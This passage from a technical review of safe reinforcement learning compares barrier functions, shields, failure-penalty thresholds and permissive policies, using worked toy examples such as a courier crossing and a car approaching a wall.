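An agent can also learn the safe actions directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, give the agent a damage signal d besides the reward. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's signal for risk, it is 1 after an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise. From it the agent learns a barrier action-value function B*(s, a), which has nothing to do with the set B of bad states:

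B*(s, a) = 0 if some policy can avoid damage with certainty after a,

B*(s, a) = −∞ if every policy then risks damage.

In a state of the maximal safe set, the safe actions are those with B*(s, a) = 0. Since the function doesn't involve rewards, the agent can learn it separately from the expected return. It starts with B(s, a) = 0 everywhere and, after each transition to a state s′, applies the update

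B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The logarithm is 0 if there was no damage and −∞ if there was. The last term is −∞ if the agent has already ruled out every action in s′. If either term is −∞, the agent permanently removes a from its permitted actions in s. One observation is enough because the definition excludes any action with a positive probability of damage.

Suppose the car has crashed twice from distance 1 and speed 2, once by braking and once by keeping its speed. The algorithm has now ruled out both actions in that state. The next time the car keeps its speed at distance 3 and speed 2, it returns to the state with no permitted actions, and the update rules out keeping speed at distance 3 and speed 2 as well. The algorithm then ends the episode before a third crash. Ending the episode prevents the crash in a simulator, but on a road the car would still hit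 the wall.

During training, an action is permitted if it hasn't yet been found unsafe, so the set of permitted actions starts too large and shrinks, as it does under the definition based on optimality. Each failure removes one action from one state, so there cannot be more failures than state-action pairs. The courier would enter the bad state at most twice, once through c and once through d.

Castellano and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where hitting a wall counts as damage and the shortest route runs through a narrow corridor. They trained 1,000 agents with the barrier function and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning, which received a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall. Both groups learned to reach the goal about equally fast. The barrier agents eventually almost stopped hitting walls, while the Q-learning agents kept hitting them because they still chose some actions at random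 and nothing removed the unsafe ones. Training was not safe from the start even with the barrier function, because the agents needed collisions to learn.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends this approach by deriving an equation that B* itself satisfies, which relates the value of each action to the values of the actions available afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) extends it to allow a fixed budget of damage. The agent tracks how much of the budget remains, and an action is acceptable if some policy is then guaranteed to keep any further damage within that amount.

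Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, extend the idea to continuous states, where the agent cannot keep a separate entry for each one. They train a neural network to estimate a function b*, which is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one. For an action that leads from s to s′ with certainty, it satisfies

b*(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b*(s′, a′),

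where i(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. Other functions satisfy the same equation. One of them labels every action unsafe: if all later actions have the value 1, so does the current one. The deletion procedure avoids this solution because it starts by treating every state that isn't bad as safe, but a network in training may settle on it. Castellano and colleagues prevent this by including states known in advance to be safe. They prove that every solution other than the trivial one describes a set of states in which the agent can remain safe forever. Many other methods add a discount factor, which makes the solution unique, but the resulting set is only approximately safe, and an agent in such a set may still be unable to avoid failure.

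How much this matters depends on how the agent uses the estimate. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. The first used a learned estimate of safety at each step. It reduced violations compared with two standard methods that had no filter, but did not eliminate them. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop without a violation. It had no violations during training in five runs of each of two tasks. This filter needs an accurate simulator and a state that the designer knows to be safe, such as standing still. It does not need all of Ω*, because one safe continuation is enough to show that an action is safe.

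None of these definitions determines what the agent should do once it is outside Ω*, where no action is safe. The overview suggests a predefined response, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds the second option into a learned filter. It gives each state a harm severity score, which is positive in bad states, and estimates the highest score that will follow each action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter makes small corrections to the agent's actions to keep this estimate at or below zero, and if no action achieves that, it favours the one with the lowest estimate. With the filter, a simulated humanoid robot that had to avoid a protected region while walking reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. When pushed hard towards a person, the robot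 gave up its balance and fell away from them. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned test as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

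## Can one definition cover both safety and optimality?

The tests described so far can contradict each other. At the crossing s1, the courier may take only c if permission depends on return, and only e if it depends on safety. Politowicz and colleagues propose a definition that covers both safety and return. They reason that an agent should avoid both unsafe actions and actions that cannot lead to the best return, so a designer can list them together. They expect such a list to keep the agent safe and speed up its learning, without the environment model that most shields need.

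### The combined definition

The proposal depends on an assumption about how the designer sets up the task. Let r_min be the smallest reward in the model. Every unsafe action must earn r_min and end the episode, and every transition that isn't a failure must earn more than r_min. For every action a that is unsafe in s,

R(s, a) = r_min, and the next state is terminal.

Politowicz and colleagues limit their analysis to deterministic MDPs, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The courier's action c does not fit this assumption because it fails with probability 0.6.

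From this assumption they infer that unsafe actions are non-permissible in the optimality sense. They appeal to the Bellman update, the rule that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and nothing afterwards, so they conclude that its return must be suboptimal. They then define two sets for each state:

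blocked(s) = unsafe(s) ∪ non-permissible(s)

allowed(s) = safe(s) ∩ permissible(s).

The shield is a post-shield. It looks up the agent's proposed action in the blocked set and, if it finds it there, substitutes the action of a backup policy:

shielded action = π(s) if π(s) is not in blocked(s), and π_backup(s) otherwise.

Since this is a lookup, the shield does not have to predict the next state. The designer also does not have to list the blocked actions for every state, because the agent is supposed to learn the rest from its rewards.

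Including optimality could also make up for a weakness of one-step safety, which this definition uses. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, a car at distance 3 with speed 2 passes the one-step test if it keeps its speed, although it then cannot avoid a crash. Suppose the car earns 1 for every step without a crash and 0 for the crash, with γ = 0.99. Keeping speed earns 1 in total. Braking lets the car stop in time and earn 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. Keeping speed is therefore non-permissible under the combined definition. However, an agent that does not know these values has to learn them by crashing.

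### When crashing gives the best return

An action can be optimal even if it gives the minimum reward and ends the episode. Ending the episode removes the agent's future rewards, which lowers its return if those rewards would have summed to a positive number and raises it if the sum would have been negative.

Suppose a car starts 20 steps from its goal. At the start it can either crash, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, or take a safe road, which gives −1 per step until the episode ends at the goal. The assumption holds because the crash gives the minimum reward and ends the episode.

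| Choice at the start | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| crash | −10 | −10 |
| drive to the goal | −20 | −18.2 |

The last figure is −(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹), or −(1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01. Crashing gives the better return in both columns, and would for any goal more than ten steps away. The optimality test therefore permits crashing and rules out driving. The combined definition blocks crashing as unsafe and driving as non-permissible, so the car has no allowed action.

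Penalizing every step is a common way to encourage short routes, but it can make an unsafe policy optimal. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) describes a chain of four states in which each step carries a penalty of 1 and an unsafe state is closer to the start than the goal is. If entering the unsafe state carries the same penalty and every move succeeds, the optimal policy goes straight there. It heads for the goal only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

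Researchers also set penalties too low in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) calculated how much crash risk published reward functions for self-driving cars would allow. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

### Repairing the inference with non-negative rewards

One way to make the inference valid is to require that every transition other than a failure earns at least 0. Let a be an unsafe action in s. It ends the episode, so Q*(s, a) = r_min. Let b be a safe action after which the agent can continue without ever failing. The rewards after b cannot lower the total, so

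Q*(s, b) ≥ R(s, b) > r_min = Q*(s, a).

The unsafe action is then suboptimal. The proof requires a safe continuation, because without one the agent fails whatever it does, and an unsafe action can be optimal. For example, if every action in s is unsafe, they all earn r_min and tie for the best return.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same rule in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, where they trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Their method multiplies the reward at each step, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of a safety violation. This discourages violations if the rewards are positive. But a reward of −1 for wasting power shrinks to −0.5 when δ is 0.5 and to 0 when δ is 1, so the penalty for wasting power is smaller while the robot violates a limit. They therefore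 express the terms for power, smoothness of movement and stability as bounded, non-negative rewards. The trained robot did not violate its hard limits, and it violated the softer ones for up to ten times less time than a robot trained without constraints.

Changing the rewards can also change which safe policy is best. If each step on the car's road earns 0 instead of −1, crashing no longer improves the return, but a 20-step road and a 200-step detour both return 0. Adding a reward of 10 for reaching the goal makes the short road better again if the designer discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the short road returns 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3, and the detour returns about 1.4.

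### How large a failure penalty has to be

The other repair keeps the negative rewards and makes failure cost more than any safe alternative. If a step costs at most c and γ is below 1, continuing forever costs at most

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100. A crash penalty above 100 therefore makes crashing worse than taking any safe road, however long. For the 20-step road, a penalty above 18.2 is enough. Without discounting, no single penalty works for roads of every length, since a goal 1,000 steps away needs a penalty above 1,000.

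These figures assume that the penalty arrives immediately. A car that brakes too late pays only when it hits the wall, and discounting makes that payment count for less at the time of the mistake. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty needed in a deterministic MDP when an unavoidable failure always happens within H steps. In their model, an agent that enters a bad state stays there and pays C on every later step, so the penalty is worth C/(1 − γ) in total. Let r_low and r_high be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_high for H steps and then −C forever. After a safe action, it can earn at least r_low forever. The safe action is always better if

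C > (r_high − r_low) / γ^H − r_high.

If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 1.11 for H = 10, so the total penalty must exceed about 111. For H = 100, the total must exceed about 273. As H approaches 0, this threshold approaches the 100 calculated above.

Thomas and colleagues used this formula in an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead and updates C from the rewards seen so far. On simulated walking and running robots, it achieved returns comparable to those of several other safe learning methods with far fewer violations. The standard versions of some of these tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed that bonus because it partly builds the safety requirement into the reward, since non-negative rewards discourage falling.

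Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for deterministic systems. If the time from losing control to failing has an upper limit T, there is a finite threshold p* such that any penalty above it makes every optimal policy safe. These policies also achieve the highest return possible for a safe policy. In discrete time the threshold is

p* = [ R_lost (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

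R_lost is the highest reward available outside the maximal safe set Ω*. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into Ω*, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value over the states in Ω*. All the rewards exclude the penalty.

Suppose the crash in the road example earns 0 apart from its penalty and happens as soon as the car leaves Ω*, so T = 0. With γ = 0.99, R_lost and R_out are 0, R_in is −1 and V_min is −18.2. The threshold is then 1/0.99 + 18.2, or about 19.2. The theorem guarantees that this threshold is sufficient but not that it is the smallest possible, and here a penalty of 18.4 would be enough.

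Dividing by γ^T makes the required penalty grow quickly for a short-sighted agent. With T = 10, this division multiplies the bracket by about 1.1 if γ is 0.99, 2.9 if γ is 0.9 and 1,024 if γ is 0.5. Designers rarely know all the quantities in the formula, but they can choose a large penalty, since exceeding the threshold does not change which policies are optimal.

With such a penalty, every optimal action in a state of Ω* is also safe, even in the recursive sense that accounts for steps after the next one. Once the agent has learned the true values, a single optimality test therefore excludes all unsafe actions, but it also excludes many safe ones.

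### Where penalties stop working

Randomness in the environment makes the required penalty harder to bound. If a risky action earns g more than a safe one and fails with probability q, and the two are otherwise equal, the penalty must exceed g/q. For the courier's action c, this threshold is 3/0.6 = 5, as before. If c failed only once in a million attempts, the threshold would be 3 million.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for randomness in a formula for tasks without discounting. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for entering an unsafe state to

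min{ r_low, (r_low − r_high) D / κ }.

D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of the episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The number κ measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. For the 20-step road, D = 20 and κ = 1, and the ordinary rewards range from −1 to 0. The formula gives −20, which equals the undiscounted return from driving to the goal.

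Taken literally, the formula does not cover many ordinary tasks. To find κ, one compares every pair of policies, takes the largest difference in their probability of ending safely from any state, and keeps the smallest result. The courier's policies (a, e) and (b, e) are both certain to end safely, so κ is 0 and the formula gives no value. Yet a penalty above 5 makes (a, e) the best policy. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid calculating κ. Their agent sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far, so the penalty grows as those estimates spread.

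Their experiments also show why designers do not simply choose a very large penalty. In a grid world with lava, where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time, they tried penalties from 0 to 5. Larger penalties lengthened training, while penalties that were too small led to unsafe behaviour. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable in practice, because very large ones can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

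Some algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the penalty result to this case but obtains a weaker guarantee. A large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe up to a tolerance δ, which the designer can make as small as they like but not zero.

Penalties also work poorly when the safety specification allows some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the risk limit takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes that action, and with one above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all mixtures of these two policies have the same penalised return, so an algorithm may learn any of them, including those that exceed the risk limit. The earlier courier example had a similar problem, since no penalty selected the policy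 (a, d).

### Enforcing safety separately from rewards

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains two policies instead of relying on penalties for safety. The task policy learns to maximise return, and the backup policy learns to minimise the probability of entering a bad state. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is below a limit ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

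The risk limits for all steps must add up to no more than ε, the total risk the designer accepts. In an episode of T steps, each step could have a limit of ε/T. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of a violation over the whole episode then stays within ε, whatever the task policy proposes. For this guarantee to hold, the backup policy must meet the bound from the start, and the shield must estimate risks correctly. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. Two other versions of the shield estimate the model or the risks from experience and need enough data before their checks are reliable.

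The rewards have no part in this guarantee, but they do affect how well the task policy learns. Goodall and Belardinelli train it with the following update, which assigns disallowed actions a value of 0:

Q(s, a) ← E[R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] if a is allowed in s,

Q(s, a) ← 0 otherwise.

The method provably converges to the best return achievable with allowed actions, provided all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. Allowed actions are then worth at least 0, so a disallowed action can never be worth more than an allowed one, and the agent can choose the allowed one when they tie.

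The road example violates this condition. Driving has a value of −18.2 and the disallowed crash has a value of 0, so the task policy keeps proposing to crash. The shield intervenes each time and keeps the car safe, but the backup policy then does the driving, and it does not account for speed. The 0 also inflates the value of any earlier state from which the car can reach the start of the road. Taking the maximum only over allowed actions would avoid both problems, as long as every state has at least one allowed action.

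Good results do not always require non-negative rewards. In a media-streaming task, RECREG had an average return of −21.4, so some rewards must have been negative. ProbShield, an earlier shield that is also given the transition probabilities, averaged −26.0. RECREG stayed safe with probability 0.951, below the target of 0.96 but within the reported margin of 0.009, while ProbShield reached 0.990. In the other three tasks of this comparison, RECREG also had a higher return than ProbShield and exceeded the safety target.

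### What the combined definition adds

If the assumption of Politowicz and colleagues held, their inference were valid and the agent knew every value, unsafe actions would all be non-permissible already. The union would then add nothing:

unsafe(s) ⊆ non-permissible(s), so blocked(s) = non-permissible(s).

The combined definition is useful only because the agent's knowledge is incomplete. A designer may know that an action causes a crash long before the agent has learned the action's value, and can add it to the blocked set at the start of training. The designer is then using the definition to give the agent knowledge in advance, so the safety of the result depends on what the designer knows.

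If the assumption fails, the combined definition can block every action, even when all rewards are positive. Suppose an unsafe shortcut is worth 5 and a safe detour is worth 1. The definition blocks the shortcut because it is unsafe and the detour because it is suboptimal. The same happens at the courier's crossing, although its random outcomes put it outside the deterministic setting.

| Action in s1 | Recursively safe? | Permissible when everything is known? | Combined verdict |
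|---|---|---|---|
| c | no | yes | blocked |
| d | no | no | blocked |
| e | yes | no | blocked |

Applying the tests in order solves this problem. The designer first removes the unsafe actions and then compares the remaining ones only with each other. Let Q_safe(s, a) be the best expected return after a if the agent takes only safe actions, and V_safe(s) the largest such value in s. The allowed actions are then

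{a ∈ A_safe(s) : Q_safe(s, a) = V_safe(s)}.

This set always contains an action if s has a safe one. At the crossing it contains e. In s0 it contains a, which is worth 2 when e is the only choice at the crossing, while b is worth 0. The resulting policy, (a, e), is the best one with no risk. RECREG's update estimates the same kind of value, and its risk limit determines which actions count as safe.

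Politowicz and colleagues say that their shield meets the two usual requirements, correctness and minimal interference. It is correct only for the unsafe actions in the blocked set, and they do not require designers to list every unsafe action. The shield also blocks safe actions that yield less reward, which is hard to reconcile with minimal interference. Politowicz and colleagues count this blocking as an advantage and call their shield more powerful than earlier ones. Blocking these actions may well speed up learning, but it interferes more than safety requires.

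### What the experiments tested

Politowicz and colleagues tested their shield on three simulated tasks, with rules they wrote by hand. In CartPole, a standard problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Lane Keeping is the steering task described earlier. In the video game FlappyBird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The researchers ran each method five times on each task.

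| Task | Actions the rule blocks | What counts as failure | With the shield | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pushes that worsen the tilt, if the pole leans more than 3° and is still tipping outwards | the pole leans 12°, or the cart leaves its track | converged in 200 episodes | had not converged after 500 |
| Lane Keeping | turns towards the edge, if the car is more than halfway there | the car leaves the road | converged in 40 episodes | struggled to find a solution |
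| FlappyBird | flapping above the gap, or not flapping below it | the bird touches a pipe | average reward of 200 after 1,550 episodes | the same after 1,750 |

The backup policies were equally simple. In CartPole and FlappyBird, the shield chose the only other action. In Lane Keeping, it reversed the steering, so a sharp right turn became an equally sharp left turn. In FlappyBird, the seemingly small gain in episodes saved more than 20 hours of computing time.

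These results show that a few simple rules can speed up learning considerably. They do not test the inference from minimum reward and termination, because all three tasks already have non-negative rewards outside failure, so no agent could gain by failing early to avoid later penalties. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, Lane Keeping gives 0, and FlappyBird gives 0.1 per step and 1 for each pair of pipes cleared.

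The blocked actions do not satisfy the assumption either. A wrong push at 4° does not end the episode. It earns the usual reward of 1, and the pole can tilt another 8° before it counts as fallen. Politowicz and colleagues argue that worsening the tilt invariably leads to failure. But if the agent can still recover after one wrong push, it loses no reward, so the push is not suboptimal. The same is true of a turn towards the edge of the road in Lane Keeping, as discussed earlier. The rules are sensible advice for balancing a pole or steering a car, but they block actions that neither part of the combined definition rules out.

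Politowicz and colleagues also compared their shield with two others. The first, like that of Alshiekh and colleagues, computes a set of safe states in advance. In CartPole, the agent using it performed better at first than the agent using the new shield, but it learned more slowly and ended with worse performance. In Lane Keeping, where the agent had only five steering actions instead of a continuous range, the car stayed on the road but often drifted close to the right edge. The agent failed to solve FlappyBird. The second shield simulates future steps with a model and rejects an action if every simulated path leads to an unsafe state. The agent using it learned fastest in FlappyBird, but its performance levelled off below that of both the agent using the new shield and the unshielded agent. In Lane Keeping, the second shield kept finding safe paths in simulation even when the car was dangerously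 close to the edge.

The comparison is of limited use because the other shields worked from incomplete safety specifications. In CartPole, the precomputed shield's specification covered only the pole's angle, although the episode also ends if the cart leaves its track. Politowicz and colleagues also attribute the model-based shield's failures in CartPole to an incomplete specification. Their own rule ignored the cart's position too, but its agent learned to handle this from the rewards. The shields also differed in how they credited rewards after an override, which may explain part of the gap in performance. The experiments therefore favour the new shield when the specification is incomplete, but do not show how it would compare with shields that have a complete one.

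Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not behave perfectly from the start, and that this kind of shield guarantees safety for only one step. In principle, the optimality half of the definition covers dangers more than one step ahead, as it did for the car approaching the wall. But a hand-written rule blocks only what its designer thought of, and in these experiments the agent had to learn about the remaining dangers by failing.

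## Why can permission belong to a set of choices and not to a single action?

Testing each action on its own, as described so far, is not always enough when the safety specification allows some risk. Suppose a robot has to pass two crossings. At each one it can wait, which is safe, or hurry, which causes an accident with probability 0.3. If the limit on risk is 0.3, hurrying passes the test at both crossings, because the test includes only the risk of that action and the lowest risk achievable afterwards. But a robot that hurries at both has an accident with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

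The alternative is to approve a set of choices together, after checking every way of combining them. Control theorists and game theorists worked with such sets long before safe reinforcement learning researchers did.

### Supervisors and permissive strategies

Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change through separate events, such as a machine finishing a part. A supervisor observes each event and then enables a set of events that may happen next. It does not choose which of them happens, and it cannot prevent some events, such as a breakdown. A set of event sequences is controllable if no unpreventable event can lead out of it. They reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal sequences.

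The survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) describes a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way, and only one of the animals can use it. The supervisor can close any door except one, which always stays open. It should give the animals as much freedom as possible, but they must never share a room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms. At first, both animals have an open exit. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in.

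This problem has a single best solution, which Ramadge and Wonham call "minimally restrictive". It exists because the union of controllable sets is also controllable, so there is one largest controllable set. The maximal safe set is unique for the same reason. Ramadge and Wonham add that other versions of the problem may have no best solution, for example when messages arrive late or events happen simultaneously.

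*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) shows that, among games where the agent may also have to make something happen, a largest correct strategy exists only in those that are essentially safety games, where the agent wins by avoiding bad positions. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives a simple example. An agent may stay where it is or leave, but it must eventually leave. A strategy that allows it to stay up to five times is correct, and so is one that allows six. There is always a larger correct strategy, but combining them all would be incorrect because the agent could stay forever.

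Bernet and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement: a winning strategy is permissive if it allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows. They proved that every such game has a permissive strategy, and a game may have several. In the example, the only memoryless way to win is to leave at once, so the strategy that allows only this is permissive, and so is the one that also allows five stays.

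Wen and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Their method first computes a permissive strategy from the specification, and the agent then learns which of the allowed actions earn the most reward. They call a strategy maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy. If one is available, an agent restricted to it can still achieve the same return as the best winning strategy.

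Every safety specification has a maximally permissive strategy. Wen and colleagues cite a sharper result, that a property has such a strategy if and only if it is a "reactive safety" property, meaning that it amounts to safety once the model includes how the agent and environment interact. Computing the strategy can take doubly exponential time in general, but it takes only linear time if the specification consists of a condition on the start and a condition on every step, such as "the two robots are never in the same cell".

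In one experiment, a robot on a three-by-three grid had to avoid another robot and keep revisiting one of two cells. The second requirement has no maximally permissive strategy, for the same reason that the requirement to leave eventually has none. Wen and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the number of moves between visits, which is a safety requirement. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 moves gave the robot more choices and increased the best learned return from 8.09 to 9.86, but learning took 276 seconds instead of 10.

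In all these games, each run either meets the specification or violates it. A bound on probability applies to all possible runs together. With such a bound, a largest solution may not exist, even for safety.

### Permissive policies and compliance

Junges and colleagues define permission for specifications with such a bound. A permissive policy θ, which they call a permissive scheduler, gives each state a set of allowed actions:

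θ(s) ⊆ A(s), with at least one action in every state.

A policy π is compliant with θ if it always chooses from these sets:

π(s) ∈ θ(s) for every state s.

The permissive policy is safe if every compliant policy keeps to the risk limit:

ρ^π(s0) ≤ λ for every π that is compliant with θ.

This last condition makes safety a property of θ as a whole, so an action can be called permitted only as part of a particular θ.

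The sets are non-exclusive, meaning that allowing one action in a state doesn't exclude any of the others, and a choice in one state doesn't restrict the choices in another. If θ allows two actions in each of ten states, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic compliant policies, and all of them must be safe. The agent may then combine its choices in any way, even at random, as it can with the actions in the maximal safe set. Its risk never exceeds that of the worst deterministic compliant policy.

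Junges and colleagues illustrate the definition with the model on which the courier example is based. It has actions a and b in s0 and actions c and d in s1, and the limit is λ = 0.3. Three of the four deterministic policies are safe, with risks of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Only (a, c) is unsafe, with a risk of 0.36. Collecting the actions that the three safe policies use gives

θ(s0) = {a, b}, θ(s1) = {c, d}.

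But (a, c) is compliant with this θ, so θ is unsafe, although it was built entirely from safe policies. (The paper misprints the second set as {b, c} and later calls this θ safe, which contradicts its own calculation.)

### Whether the courier may take action c

The full courier example also has action e, which always reaches the goal from s1. With λ = 0.3, three permissive policies compare as follows.

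| Allowed in s0 | Allowed in s1 | Riskiest compliant policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | d, e | (a, d), with risk 0.24 | safe |
| b | c, d, e | (b, c), with risk 0.24 | safe |
| a, b | c, d, e | (a, c), with risk 0.36 | unsafe |

The third row is the union of the first two. Unions of controlled-invariant sets are always controlled-invariant, but a union of safe permissive policies can be unsafe.

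Whether the courier may take c therefore depends on which actions the designer allows in s0. If the courier may take a, it arrives in s1 with a probability of up to 0.6. An action there may then fail with probability at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which rules out c. If the courier may take only b, it arrives with probability 0.4, so the limit in s1 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and c is acceptable. Whether the courier may take a likewise depends on c, because the designer cannot allow both.

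If a designer allows every action that some safe policy uses, then a and c are both allowed, because (a, d) and (b, c) are safe. But the courier could then choose (a, c), which is unsafe. If the designer instead allows an action only when every policy that uses it is safe, the courier loses both a and c, even though giving up either one would be enough.

The conflict depends on the risk limit. For each limit, the next table lists the safe permissive policies to which the designer cannot add another action without making them unsafe.

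| Risk limit λ | Safe permissive policies that allow no further action |
|---|---|
| below 0.16 | {a, b} with {e} |
| 0.16 to just under 0.24 | {a, b} with {e}, or {b} with {d, e} |
| 0.24 to just under 0.36 | {a, b} with {d, e}, or {b} with {c, d, e} |
| 0.36 or more | {a, b} with {c, d, e} |

A stricter limit leaves fewer choices. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a related kind of certificate, which is most permissive when it gives no assurance of safety. The designer has to choose between solutions only in the middle of the table, because there is just one at either end.

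### Two meanings of "maximal"

Junges and colleagues call a permissive policy maximal if it contains every safe policy. The entries in the last table are maximal in a weaker sense, since adding any action to them would make them unsafe. The two meanings coincide for the maximal safe set, where a single collection of safe actions contains every safe policy and cannot be enlarged without becoming unsafe. For the courier with λ = 0.3, two permissive policies are maximal in the weaker sense, but neither contains every safe policy. The only permissive policy that does is in the third row of the first table, and it is unsafe.

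A rule with memory, where permission can depend on the path so far, solves the problem in this case. The designer can allow d and e after a, and all three actions after b. The highest risk is then 0.24, and the rule contains all five safe deterministic policies. Junges and colleagues mention memory as a theoretical solution but work with memoryless rules.

Memory of the agent's path is not always enough for a shield to decide whether to allow an action. In an example from Heck and colleagues, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one action certainly leads to a bad state and another avoids it, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two states is safe, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to reach a bad state. When the agent arrives in the first state, whether the dangerous action is safe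 depends on what the agent would have done in the second, which the path so far doesn't show. The shield must therefore forbid the dangerous action in at least one of the states, and so interfere with a safe policy.

This proves that, when safety is defined by a probability bound, a shield cannot in general be safe and also allow every safe policy. Heck and colleagues show why with a more general result. If a shield allows several policies, and each path that another policy can produce agrees with at least one of them, the shield allows that other policy too. They call this "history mixing", and it extends non-exclusivity to rules with memory.

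Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without losing its guarantee. A model may have many saturated shields, as in the example, where the designer can allow the dangerous action in either state but not both. They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so they start with a cautious shield and add permissions one at a time, using histories from a log or from the agent's current run. The shield stays safe as it approaches saturation, but it may need a great many histories to become permissive.

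### Conflict sets

A designer could also keep all the safe policies by listing the combinations of actions that the agent must avoid. Junges and colleagues call such a combination a conflict set. For the courier with λ = 0.3, the only minimal conflict set is {a, c}. It is minimal because removing either action resolves the conflict. Forbidding a and c together preserves all five safe deterministic policies, but this rule is no longer a separate list of actions for each state.

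Their formal definition needs a small correction. It counts a set of actions as a conflict set if some unsafe policy uses all of them. Taken literally, this makes {a}, and even the empty set, a conflict set. Their example and proof work if the definition instead requires every policy that uses all of the actions to be unsafe.

The number of minimal conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. To prove this, Junges and colleagues use a chain of n states that leads to a bad state, where n is even. In each state, one action moves on along the chain with certainty. The other moves on with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a harmless state. An agent that takes the certain action k times reaches the bad state with probability 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The risk limit is

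λ = 0.5^(n/2 + 1),

so the agent may take the certain action n/2 − 1 times but not n/2 times. Any choice of n/2 states in which it takes that action is a minimal conflict set.

For n = 4, the risk limit is 0.125. Taking the certain action in one state gives a risk of exactly 0.125, which is within the limit, but taking it in two states gives 0.25, which exceeds it. Each of the six pairs of states is therefore a minimal conflict set. The number of minimal conflict sets rises to 184,756 for n = 20 and about 138 billion for n = 40.

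Junges and colleagues conclude that an exact representation of all the safe policies is probably not feasible. The proof shows only that listing the conflicts is infeasible. In this example, the rule "take the certain action fewer than n/2 times" can replace the list. But such a short rule exists only because the states are so alike, and it requires the agent to keep count or to plan the whole policy in advance. Permissive policies avoid the long list by leaving out some safe policies. In the chain with n = 20, such a policy can allow both actions in nine of the states and only the less certain one in the rest. There are 167,960 ways to choose the nine.

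### Measuring permissiveness

Designers need a way to compare so many candidates. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, one permissive policy is more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. This leaves many pairs incomparable, including the courier's two solutions for λ = 0.3. The second assigns each permissive policy a number.

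Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, charge a penalty ψ(s, a) for disallowing action a in state s. A lower total means a more permissive policy. A static penalty adds up the charges over all states:

static penalty of θ = Σ over s of Σ over a ∉ θ(s) of ψ(s, a).

A dynamic penalty applies each time the agent visits a state with disallowed actions. The total penalty is the expected sum over a run, under the compliant policy that makes this sum highest. Disallowing actions in a state that the agent rarely visits therefore adds little to the total.

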